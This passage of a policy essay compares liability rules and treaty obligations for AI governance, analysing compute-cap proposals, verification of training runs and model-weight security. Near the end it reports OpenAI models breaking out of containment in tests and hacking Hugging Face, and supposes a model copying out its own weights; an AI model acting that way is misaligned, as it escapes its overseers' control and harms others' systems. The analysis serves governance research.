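If the company has to pay in full for every theft, its costs are the same as society's, so it chooses 30 without anyone telling it what good security looks like. A court applying this rule only needs to know that the theft happened and how much damage it did. Under a negligence rule, the court must also find out how much care the company took and how much it should have taken.

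The result changes if the company can't pay for the whole loss. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. If the company in the example has only 300, a theft costs it 300 and leaves other people with the remaining 700. Its expected costs for the four options are now 60, 40, 42 and 69, so it spends 10. This saves it only 2 compared with spending 30, but raises the chance of theft from 4% to 10%.

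Now suppose the company pays for a theft only if it spent less than 30 on security. If it spends 30, its total cost is 30, compared with 40 if it spends 10. It therefore goes back to spending 30, even though it still has only 300. The reward for spending 30 is bigger under the conduct standard because doing so removes the liability entirely, while under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely.

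The standard of 30 works only if the company can pay more than 200, and strict liability only if it can pay more than about 333. A company with less than 200 would rather skimp on security and risk losing everything it has.

A low chance of being caught weakens liability in the same way as an inability to pay. If the company could pay 1,000 but victims traced only 30% of thefts back to it, its expected payment per theft would again be 300, and it would again choose 10. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) includes both problems among four factors that affect whether liability or direct safety regulation works better. The other two are the cost of running each system and whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk.

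The conduct standard's advantage here depends on the numbers, and not every economic model supports it. Shavell's 1986 model assumes that taking care doesn't use up the company's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports that when spending on care does reduce those assets, strict liability can produce more care than negligence does. The change makes little difference in this example. If the security budget comes out of the same 300, the company's costs under strict liability are 60, 39, 40.8 and 67.2, so it still chooses 10, and the conduct standard still raises that to 30.

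### When the standard is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the regulator knew 30 was the right figure. If the regulator sets the standard at 10, the company spends 10 and owes nothing when thieves succeed, which they do in one year out of ten. This happens even if the company could pay for every theft in full. Under strict liability, a company that could pay in full would spend 30 no matter how little the regulator knew about security.

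Setting the standard too high can also backfire. Suppose it is 60. A company that can pay in full complies, because falling short would cost it at least 70, and society wastes 20. The company with only 300 does not comply, because complying would cost it 60, while spending 10 and risking the penalty would cost only 40 in total. It then provides as little security as it would under the lax standard.

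A standard also improves only the kinds of care that it covers. In Shavell's example, a court can check how fast a driver was going but not how often he looked in the mirror. Negligence therefore gives him a reason to watch only his speed, whereas strict liability also gives him a reason to check the mirror. A data centre operator might similarly buy the locks and cameras that a treaty lists but take little care over which employees it trusts.

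A standard of care can also leave too much risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, shows that careful drivers who owe nothing for the accidents that remain will drive too many miles. In the example, a company that meets the standard pays 30 a year to keep a model, while the cost to everyone is 70. It will therefore keep a second, equally dangerous model that is worth only 50 to it. Under full liability it would have to pay 70, so it would not keep the second model.

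Parties who can't predict how a court will judge them tend to take more care than they should. In one of Shavell's examples, the court mistakes moderate care for no care a third of the time, and the parties respond by taking high care, although moderate care would be best for society. That extra care might be acceptable when protecting model weights, but it may go into the wrong things. Shavell mentions that a doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart might also order an unnecessary electrocardiogram because a court can verify it.

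Governments don't calculate like this company, and a ministry's budget depends on much besides the penalty for breaking a treaty, so the example suggests the direction of these effects but not their size. The ceiling on payment applies to governments too. No country could compensate the world for an engineered pandemic, and other states can rarely force a powerful government to pay for anything. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see the same weakness in American tort law, the law on compensation for harm. They conclude that it can't give a company a financial reason to prevent harms that would cost more than the company is worth.

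Another drawback of both rules is that a court applies them only after somebody has suffered harm. Shavell (2012) contrasts negligence with regulation, under which officials can check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong. Waiting for harm is cheaper. At the best level of security in the example, a court would examine the company about once in 25 years, while an inspectorate might visit every year. But this saving is worth little if the first theft is the catastrophe. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better for society than relying on either alone.

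### A ban that comes too late

Some campaigners want an international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and they define the banned systems as any that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer Katalina Hernández objects to this definition in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025). If only the catastrophe shows that a system fell under the ban, the law can't apply until it is too late, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. She wants the law to forbid measurable precursors instead, with strict liability for developers, meaning they are liable regardless of care or intent. In treaty terms, this is an obligation of result attached to a precursor, so a developer can breach it before any harm occurs.

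The first half of her argument is hard to fault, but the second half needs more support, because an obligation of conduct can also apply before any harm occurs if failing to take the measure is itself the breach. One of her own examples, the EU privacy law known as the General Data Protection Regulation, allows fines for inadequate security measures even if no one has broken in, and "adequate" is a standard of care. Another, European product liability, applies regardless of how careful the manufacturer was, but only after a defective product has done damage. The closest match to her argument is American export-control law, which makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

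Her better reason for preferring fixed lines is that companies are good at exploiting vague ones. She compares them with multinationals that avoid perhaps 80% of the tax the law meant them to pay and can prove with audited books that this is legal. She also worries that companies will treat fines as a business expense, and the invented example supports this concern. Fixing the fine at 300 for a theft that does 1,000 of damage has the same effect as the company being able to pay only 300, and the company chooses 10. A precursor rule makes it easier to set a large enough penalty, because the penalty only has to exceed what the developer gains by crossing the line, not match the harm of a catastrophe.

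Hernández takes nuclear agreements as her model. Her examples of bright lines include zero-yield testing, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These examples differ in legal status. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to plan inspections, and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports. The examples show that governments can agree on numbers even for nuclear weapons, but not that states will accept strict liability for crossing such lines.

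### When the line stops tracking the danger

The danger can also change while the limit set by a rule stays fixed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls this failure misspecification. Lawmakers often regulate something measurable as a proxy for what they care about, and a rule is misspecified when the proxy no longer serves its purpose. Such a rule can be underinclusive, missing things it should cover, or overinclusive, covering things it should not.

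The article gives an example from arms control. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then built a system that sent missiles into an orbital path and brought them down on their targets before they had circled the Earth. On the usual reading of the treaty, the missiles were never in orbit, so the Soviet Union was not in breach. The two countries did not agree to a ban that named such missiles until 1979.

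Ordinary technical progress undermined American export controls on supercomputers. In 1991 the controls covered any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Faster computers soon became common abroad, so the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. By then the exact figure hardly mattered, because buyers could link large numbers of ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept controls based on this measure until 2006. A compute threshold in an AI agreement would be much the same kind of precursor.

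Misspecification is a bigger problem for obligations of result than for obligations of conduct. If a fixed threshold becomes outdated, a state can comply fully while the danger grows, and no one has grounds for a legal complaint. A duty to take all necessary measures adapts better, since what is necessary changes with the risk. Hernández expects companies to game compute caps and would prefer thresholds based on what a model can do, such as copying itself, acquiring resources or systematically deceiving people. These capabilities are more closely tied to the danger, but they are harder to quantify, and a developer may discover them only after training the model. Capability thresholds therefore lose some of the clarity that made strict liability attractive.

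Drafters still have reason to use fixed lines. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's observation that "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40. A country can have both rules, and most do. An AI agreement could likewise forbid runs above a threshold and require each party to act against any dangerous model it knows about, whatever the model's size.

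The article also recommends writing a rule's purpose into its text, so that courts can interpret the stand-in sensibly. This helps when the wording is unclear, but probably not when it is clear. A 1992 American law on home taping excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive from its definition of digital recordings. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the appeals court recognised that following the plain words would make the law largely ineffective, but it followed them anyway.

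### What can an outsider see?

Which form works better also depends on what other states can observe. If thieves copy a model and post it online, everyone can see the result. An obligation of result is then easy to enforce, because nobody has to inspect the ministry that was supposed to prevent the theft.

Duties to take specific measures work better when outsiders can check the measures but not the outcome, as is often the case. For example, someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never know. If states had a duty to prevent every theft, a government that never looked for thefts would report a perfect record, while one that looked carefully would keep reporting breaches of the duty. Outsiders can still check whether a licensing law exists, how many inspectors the ministry employs and how many sites they visited. However, states may put their effort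 into whatever outsiders count.

Sometimes outsiders can see neither a state's conduct nor the result. A government might, for example, train a model on a secret budget in a military data centre that no foreigner may enter. Neither form of obligation is much use on its own in such a case. Whether the state has agreed to declare its data centres and admit inspectors matters more than the wording of the main promise, because without that agreement neither a strict promise nor a lenient one can be enforced.

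Compulsory insurance would shift the checking to an insurer, but the insurer would also need to see the company's efforts. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that insurance requirements tend to improve precautions when insurers can observe care and to weaken them when they can't. In the invented example, an insurer that can see the company's spending would charge 40 a year for full cover if the company spends 30 on security, and 100 if it spends only 10. The company chooses to spend 30, because its total is then 70 instead of 110. If the insurer can't see the spending, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured company spends nothing on security.

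### Does a softer promise bring in more states?

Even a well-designed duty is of little use if the important countries refuse to sign the agreement, so negotiators often soften clauses. Political scientists disagree about what negotiators lose by doing this.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. When governments fail, the usual causes are unclear wording, limited capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy or a society. Punishment does little about any of these, so Chayes and Chayes preferred openness, discussion and practical help. On this view, a duty of effort that brings in a hundred states is a good start, because the treaty's institutions can help those states improve.

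George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with most treaties because most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty while the others comply, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment to hold it together. If this argument is right, a near-perfect record of compliance with an AI agreement might only mean that the agreement required nothing difficult.

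Environmental treaties provide evidence for both sides. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for developed countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when its emissions were far above its target. The Paris Agreement made the targets themselves non-binding, and nearly every country joined. But the Montreal Protocol of 1987 sets fixed dates for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. It gave developing countries money and extra time, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A treaty can therefore keep binding targets and still attract members if it makes joining worthwhile, though replacing a few chemicals was far easier than replacing fossil fuels.

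For AI, the answer probably differs between countries. A poor state that breaks a promise to inspect data centres may simply lack engineers, the kind of failure the Chayeses had in mind. A state whose companies are racing to build the most capable model has a strong incentive to overlook violations, and good intentions are a weak safeguard against that. Only a few countries host frontier developers, so a treaty that holds those few to strict commitments might do more than a weak one with 190 members, at least until companies start moving their training runs to countries outside it.

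A duty of conduct can reduce this conflict, because due diligence already requires more of states with more capacity. A fixed result applies equally to every state unless the drafters set different figures or dates for different groups, as they did in the Montreal Protocol.

### Making effort checkable

A treaty can make a promise of effort specific by setting minimum measures. This prevents the most basic failure, in which a state does almost nothing and calls it reasonable. State A had two inspectors for forty data centres, and without a fixed minimum, a tribunal would have had to work out for itself how many were enough. If the treaty required a licensing law and two visits a year to each large data centre, anyone with access to the records could see whether A had fallen short.

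However, a party can easily treat the floor as all it has to do, like the company that spent 10 because the standard was 10. The clause should therefore state that meeting the floor does not fulfil the wider duty. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts already take this approach to companies, typically treating compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

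Floors also go out of date. Suppose thieves improve, so that spending 30 now leaves a 15% chance of theft and spending 60 leaves 5%. The total costs are 180 and 110, so spending 60 is now better. A company fully liable for every theft would move to 60 on its own, but one that only has to meet the old standard would stay at 30 and leave other people with an expected loss of 150 a year. The treaty's drafters can avoid this by referring to a technical standard that experts revise, instead of writing the figure into the text.

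Updates to the rules are useful only if they are quick. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the chipmaker Nvidia responded by selling modified versions that complied with the rules. Although the department could act alone, it did not close that gap until a year later. Changing a treaty would take far longer if every parliament had to consent to each change. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten existing controls by a vote that also binds those who voted against it. Governments may resist giving that power to a body that regulates their most valuable companies, and might agree only if they could opt out of a change within a few months.

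Duties to keep records deal with missing evidence. Without them, a careless state may be better off than a careful one, because it has no files for anyone to use against it. Shavell describes the same problem in companies. A firm that begins to investigate a risk may produce evidence that later convinces a court it could have done more, so it may decide not to investigate. A treaty can remove this advantage by making a missing record a breach in itself. State A would then have to log each warning it received and what its inspectors did about it, and B could complain if the log was empty after a letter like the one from its embassy.

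Records are of little help to B if A won't hand them over, a problem that reversing the burden of proof addresses. As under the softened obligation of result in Belgian private law, B would only have to show that an oversized run took place, and A would then have to prove its care. But a government that was careful but kept poor records could lose its case, and one with real secrets would want to show its files to a small confidential panel instead of to its rival. B may also be unable to prove that the run happened, so the treaty should shift the burden when A refuses an inspection or can't produce its logs.

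Periodic review is meant to catch rules that no longer serve their purpose, but many existing review requirements fail to do this because agencies treat them as a formality. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (2026) warns that measures of AI degrade when people optimise for them, and calls for oversight that can detect when its own instruments are losing accuracy. A review would be harder to fake if it had to answer a specific question, such as whether any model below the threshold had shown an ability that was supposed to appear only above it. The treaty could also require the parties to vote on a new threshold whenever the answer was yes.

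The remaining failure is backsliding. A state might join with thirty inspectors, find that the floor requires only ten, and dismiss the other twenty to please a developer thinking of moving abroad. Other states with their own developers would then feel pressure to do the same. A clause against weakening safeguards forbids such cuts even when the state still meets the floor. Many trade agreements similarly bar the parties from relaxing their labour or environmental laws to attract business.

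A clause that bars states from weakening their safeguards must leave room for change, or it will preserve safeguards that no longer work. It could let a state replace one safeguard with another that protects at least as well, provided the state first explains the change to the other parties. The clause also gives governments a reason to be cautious at the start, since a ministry that can never cut its inspectors may decide not to hire them. A trial period, during which a state could withdraw new safeguards that go beyond the agreed minimum, would reduce that fear.

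## Should limits on computing power be fixed results?

Computing power is a natural candidate for a fixed limit because inspectors can count chips and operations, whereas nobody can reliably predict before training how dangerous a model will be. Three published proposals contain such limits. No government has adopted any of them, but they are detailed enough to show what each promise would mean if one state accused another of breaking it.

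### Three proposals, clause by clause

The longest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The articles would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Any run above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the same three numbers. The ban would rule out a training run like that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which used more than ten times the permitted compute.

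*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Moratorium Threshold. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty, under which large training runs may go ahead unless auditors find the risk unacceptable. It leaves the computing-power threshold to national AI safety institutes. The proposal is a list of recommendations, so its wording is looser than a treaty's would be.

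| Proposal | Duty | Key words | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The state's own runs | "agrees to not conduct" | Fixed |
| | Private runs | "prohibits and prevents", "not permit" | Disputed |
| | Reporting runs above 10^22 in advance | "shall report any training run" | Fixed |
| | Runs the state discovers | "must report" and halt | Fixed, once the state knows |
| | Large chip clusters | "ensures" they are in declared facilities | Probably fixed |
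| | Loose chips | "reasonable efforts" to monitor | Effort |
| Miotti | Systems above 10^24 | "undertakes to prohibit" | Fixed duty to make a law |
| | Emergency plans to stop a run | "developing and testing" | Fixed measure |
| | Enforcement | "appropriate measures" | Effort |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Cloud companies' reports | "to the best of their ability" | Effort, by firms |
| | Pausing a dangerous model | "should ensure" | Fixed outcome, if the treaty made it binding |

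The reporting duty in the MIRI draft is stricter than it looks because it covers private training runs as well as the government's own. If a company hides a run from State A's ministry, the ministry can't report it, and State A has breached the duty as written even though it didn't know about the run. State B might prefer this complaint to one about a banned run, since it would only have to prove a run a hundredth of the size.

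The duty on discovered runs begins when the government learns of a run above the limits. A fixed duty seems fair at that point, because the government has the facts and can send the police. But it conflicts with an absolute ban, because a government that reports a run admits breaking the ban. Under the MIRI draft, a confirmed violation can lead to sanctions or the loss of AI hardware, so some ministries would stop the run without reporting it.

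Miotti's main clause is weaker than it first appears, because a state can meet the duty to prohibit large runs by making them illegal, even if a firm then breaks the law. The state must also take "appropriate measures" to enforce the law, which is a duty of effort. In his summary, Miotti writes that the parties agree not to develop such systems, but the article itself has no separate promise about a government's own projects. A tribunal would probably infer one, as the International Court of Justice did in the Srebrenica case, where it held that a state bound to prevent genocide must also not commit it.

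The weaker verb may have been the better choice, because Miotti's ban also covers possession and use. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released many of the weights to the public. A state that promised that nobody on its territory possessed such a model would break the promise on the first day. The MIRI draft lets existing models stay in use and limits only how much further training they receive.

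A fixed limit also depends on how operations are counted. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A firm could finish an enormous run and argue that hardly any of it counted toward the limit. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher.

In the conditional treaty, "to the best of their ability" applies to cloud companies, which must report how much computing power each customer uses. The state's own duty is to impose that rule on them. Suppose a developer splits one run among three cloud companies, and none of them sees anything unusual. The companies have reported what they could and the state has its rule in force, so it is hard to say who has breached a duty. Scholefield and colleagues also give states "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement,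 and anyone drafting a treaty from the proposal would have to decide whether that phrase makes the state answerable for a run that goes undetected in this way.

### Does "prevent" mean guarantee?

A fixed result is easy to justify for a state's own training runs. A government can find out what its laboratories and armed forces are training and order them to stop, so there is little reason to excuse a breach because the government tried to prevent it. A secret military project would be hard to prove under either kind of obligation.

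The duty to stop private training runs is harder to classify as an obligation of conduct or result. The MIRI draft requires each party to prevent these runs, and a party would have good precedents for reading this as a duty of care. The International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide that way, and the 2011 seabed mining opinion read "ensure" in much the same way. Even the words "not permit" may not create an obligation of result, since the *Alabama* arbitrators looked for negligence under similar wording.

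B would point to the draft's wording. Each party "ensures" that every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) is in a declared facility, but need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and gathering of loose chips. Since the drafters wrote "reasonable efforts" in one paragraph, they presumably wanted something stronger where they left it out. B could also cite the commentary's statement that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". B's reading is stronger, but not by enough for either government to rely on it.

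Whether the limits are obligations of conduct or of result might not matter for the gravest consequences. The draft lets parties sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, if this is necessary and proportionate and there is credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits. It also presumes that unauthorised development over the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Even if State A had inspected diligently, another country could still attack a private data centre on its soil.

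### Chemical plants and uranium

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats governments and private people differently. Under Article I, each state accepts a fixed obligation "never under any circumstances" to develop or use chemical weapons. Under Article VII, each state must prohibit people on its territory from doing what the Convention forbids to states, and must pass criminal laws to that effect. It must also "not permit" such activity in any place under its control.

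These two duties overlap because a government normally controls its own territory. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent it had made in Japan, on the Tokyo subway. If the Convention had been in force, Japan could have met its duty to prohibit with a criminal law, but whether it had "permitted" the sarin plant would have depended on whether a state can permit something it doesn't know about. The question did not arise because the Convention took effect only in 1997. The MIRI draft applies "not permit" to every entity within a state's jurisdiction, so it has the same uncertainty.

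The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty handles the problem of hidden activity better. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and under Article III they also agree to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. The agreements that implement these safeguards require the state to account for its material, so an undeclared stock can be a breach even if nobody proves that the state was building a bomb. In 2005 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to report nuclear material and activities, without needing to find a weapon.

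An AI agreement could use chips in the same way. If A must declare every large cluster, B can complain about an undeclared one without proving what it was used for. A serious weakness of the comparison is that Article III imposes safeguards only on states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections on their own terms. An agreement on compute would have to go much further and put inspectors inside the two leading AI powers.

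### What can inspectors see?

At a declared data centre, inspectors could check chips against a list of serial numbers, meter the electricity, and monitor the traffic between machines. The operator would declare what the chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. There is precedent for constant supervision of private businesses, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

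The difficulty is undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at half their theoretical speed. The middle column of the table below scales that figure up, and the last column gives the rough assessment in the draft of whether outsiders could find such a site.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Could others find it? |
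|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 months | Quite difficult at this size and below |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Yes, it is hard to hide |

The times for the largest sites are too short, because big clusters waste some of their capacity. Even so, a developer could cross the threshold in under two weeks with a cluster that foreign intelligence might well miss. A thousand H100s and their cooling draw roughly 1.5 megawatts, no more than many factories, so satellite images and electricity bills may show nothing unusual. The MIRI draft therefore relies heavily on tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them.

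Some technical checks might eventually reduce the need for on-site inspectors. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between machines could block training while still allowing finished models to run. Chips might also report their own use, though Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. In 2026 MIRI published studies of cable limits, sealed areas in chips that could support private monitoring, and whether a covert training run spread over many sites could get around a ban. These were still research questions, and a treaty signed today would have to depend mainly on inspectors.

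### A number that shrinks

Even if inspection works and everyone obeys the cap, it loses force over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a cap of *C* allows after *t* years what would have required *C* × *g*^*t* at the start. With a threefold yearly gain, 10^24 FLOP can achieve after two years what required 9 × 10^24 at the start. To keep blocking the same models, the cap would by then have to fall to a ninth of its original level.

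The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and others. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. A far higher number appears in the title of a December 2025 post from MIRI, "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year". The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, because catch-up progress means matching what an earlier model could do, which is easier than advancing the frontier. However, catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a cap meant to keep a known danger out of reach.

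| Yearly gain | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years | Cap needed to stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

In the last row, 16 H100s could finish a forbidden run in about five hours. Progress may also come in sudden jumps that the average doesn't show. Ho and his colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

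All three proposals therefore let somebody change the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues give that power to the safety institutes. Miotti's treaty has the parties review the threshold every year and gives a new agency the power to adjust it, but only commits the parties to negotiate in good faith about creating that agency. In the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body can change the threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China, the council's first two members, each have a veto.

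If either vetoes a cut, the old number stands and the cap keeps weakening. Drafters could reverse this default by making the cap fall on a schedule unless the technical body chooses another figure. MIRI has already reversed a similar default elsewhere. An earlier version, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treated thirty days' silence from the agency as approval of a monitored run. The current draft requires written consent.

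Lowering the cap can keep it effective only for a limited time. If training efficiency triples each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in a week. Scher and colleagues accept this, and it is their main reason for also proposing restrictions on research into more efficient training. A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips, so a revisable cap only delays the problem.

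### Is any of this verifiable?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that limits on computing power can't be verified against a rival that means to cheat, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". They expect China to sign and cheat while American law forces American firms to comply. As evidence that controls on hardware can be evaded, they cite three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. They disclose in a footnote that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing most of this argument, and that they edited it. The argument could still be right,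 but it shouldn't be given extra weight as expert testimony about inspections.

The legal brief example concerns the use of a finished model, whereas a compute cap limits the training of new ones, which takes chips, electricity and time. The smuggling cases are a stronger objection to a cap, since a thousand diverted chips may be enough for a forbidden training run. They also somewhat weaken Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal that the United States deny chips to its rivals. But an export control that leaks a tenth of the chips still slows a rival down, while a cap with the same leak might fail completely.

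Scher and colleagues reply that no single method has to catch everything. Their draft combines chip tracking, national intelligence, interviews with researchers, whistleblower protection and short-notice inspections. It also puts the burden on the hardware's owner, because chips must be switched off if inspectors can't verify their use. This is a good answer for declared sites. For undeclared ones, they concede that a government willing to undermine its own search for chips would be a significant challenge.

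The MIRI draft's inspection rules make verification even harder. Short-notice inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's own council vote to stop it. Both countries would still spy on each other, as the draft expects, but an AI agreement would be easier to verify if it copied the chemical weapons rule.

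If Dodge and Hochberg are right about cheating, a promise of effort is the worst kind to accept from a rival, because the evidence of effort is in the rival's own files. With a fixed cap, the violation is at least indisputable once a defector or an intercepted message reveals a training run over the limit. Their objection therefore counts more against relying on trust than against fixed limits.

### A model clause

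The clause below requires a fixed result where a government can see what is happening and imposes a duty of conduct where it can't. State A's forty large data centres would all be on the register, so State B would only have to prove that the oversized run took place there. For a run in an unmarked warehouse, B would have to show that A had not looked hard enough. A government might leave a data centre off the register to get the easier standard. Paragraph 2 is worded to prevent this, and paragraph 4 removes the penalty for honest reporting.

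1. No Party shall conduct a training run above the cap.
2. Each Party shall ensure that no one conducts a training run above the cap, wholly or partly, at a registered data centre on its territory, or at a site that the Party knew or should have known it had to register. It is no defence that the Party took care.
3. Each Party shall use all means reasonably available to it to find and stop training runs above the cap anywhere else on its territory. At a minimum, it shall register every site it can identify with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, keep records of AI chip sales, and investigate every credible warning within 14 days. Omitting any of these steps is a breach whether or not a run takes place. Completing them does not by itself fulfil this paragraph.
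4. A Party that discovers a private training run above the cap shall halt it at once and report it within 72 hours. If the Party does so before another Party raises the matter, and did not know of the run earlier, the run does not place it in breach of paragraph 2.
5. The cap is 10^24 FLOP, counted as 16-bit equivalents or in the format used, whichever is higher. Each year it falls to one third of its previous level, unless the technical body sets a different figure.

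## What can a state or firm promise about the security of model weights?

A cap on training runs does nothing about models that already exist. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes how much money this could save a thief. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model like it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief would also need to know the model's basic design, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

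An AI agreement could require that model weights not be stolen. This would be an obligation of result, and states and firms would find it hard to keep.

### Why theft is hard to rule out

RAND lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used most of them against real targets. Strong protection against one method doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A developer might encrypt its main store of weights and still have them stolen from a spare copy that a researcher kept on a less secure machine. Attackers also adapt, and some governments have found new methods years or decades before anyone else.

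Even a very good defence is likely to fail if it is attacked enough times. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a company faces twenty serious attacks a year and stops each with 98% probability. The chance of a theft is about 33% in the first year and 70% over three years. A state that had promised no thefts would probably be in breach within three years, even though the company stopped nearly every attack.

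The victim of a model weight theft may not notice it. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but that doesn't show that none has occurred.

Once model weights have leaked, nobody can be confident of recovering every copy. Police who recover a stolen painting know that the thief no longer has it, but if they seize a laptop with stolen weights on it, there may be a hundred other copies.

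The word "stolen" is also ambiguous. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of a language model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online, which was a leak but perhaps not a theft. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that senior American officials had called distillation "stealing". Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which can copy some abilities without access to the weights. The same newsletter reported that OpenAI models had broken out of containment during internal tests and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. A model with such skills might copy its own weights out without a human thief.

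A better clause would require that no unauthorised copy leave the developer's protected systems. This would cover leaks and escapes as well as theft, and leave distillation to a separate rule.

### The case for promising it anyway

The developer decides whether to train the model, how many copies exist, and who has access to them. The people a stolen model might harm have no control over these decisions. The developer is therefore best placed to prevent a theft, and making it bear the whole loss gives it a reason to do so.

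Strict liability also avoids some arguments that a regulator might be unable to settle. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a number in the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A regulator writing a list of precautions has to decide who is right, while strict liability leaves that decision to the company. But strict liability works badly when the company can't pay for the damage, as the earlier example of the company with only 300 showed.

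A treaty between states raises another difficulty because the thief may be a party to it. If state A has strictly promised that weights will not be stolen, and state B's intelligence service steals them from a company in A, then A is in breach towards B. A tribunal would be unlikely to let B benefit from its own theft, but A would first have to prove that B was responsible.

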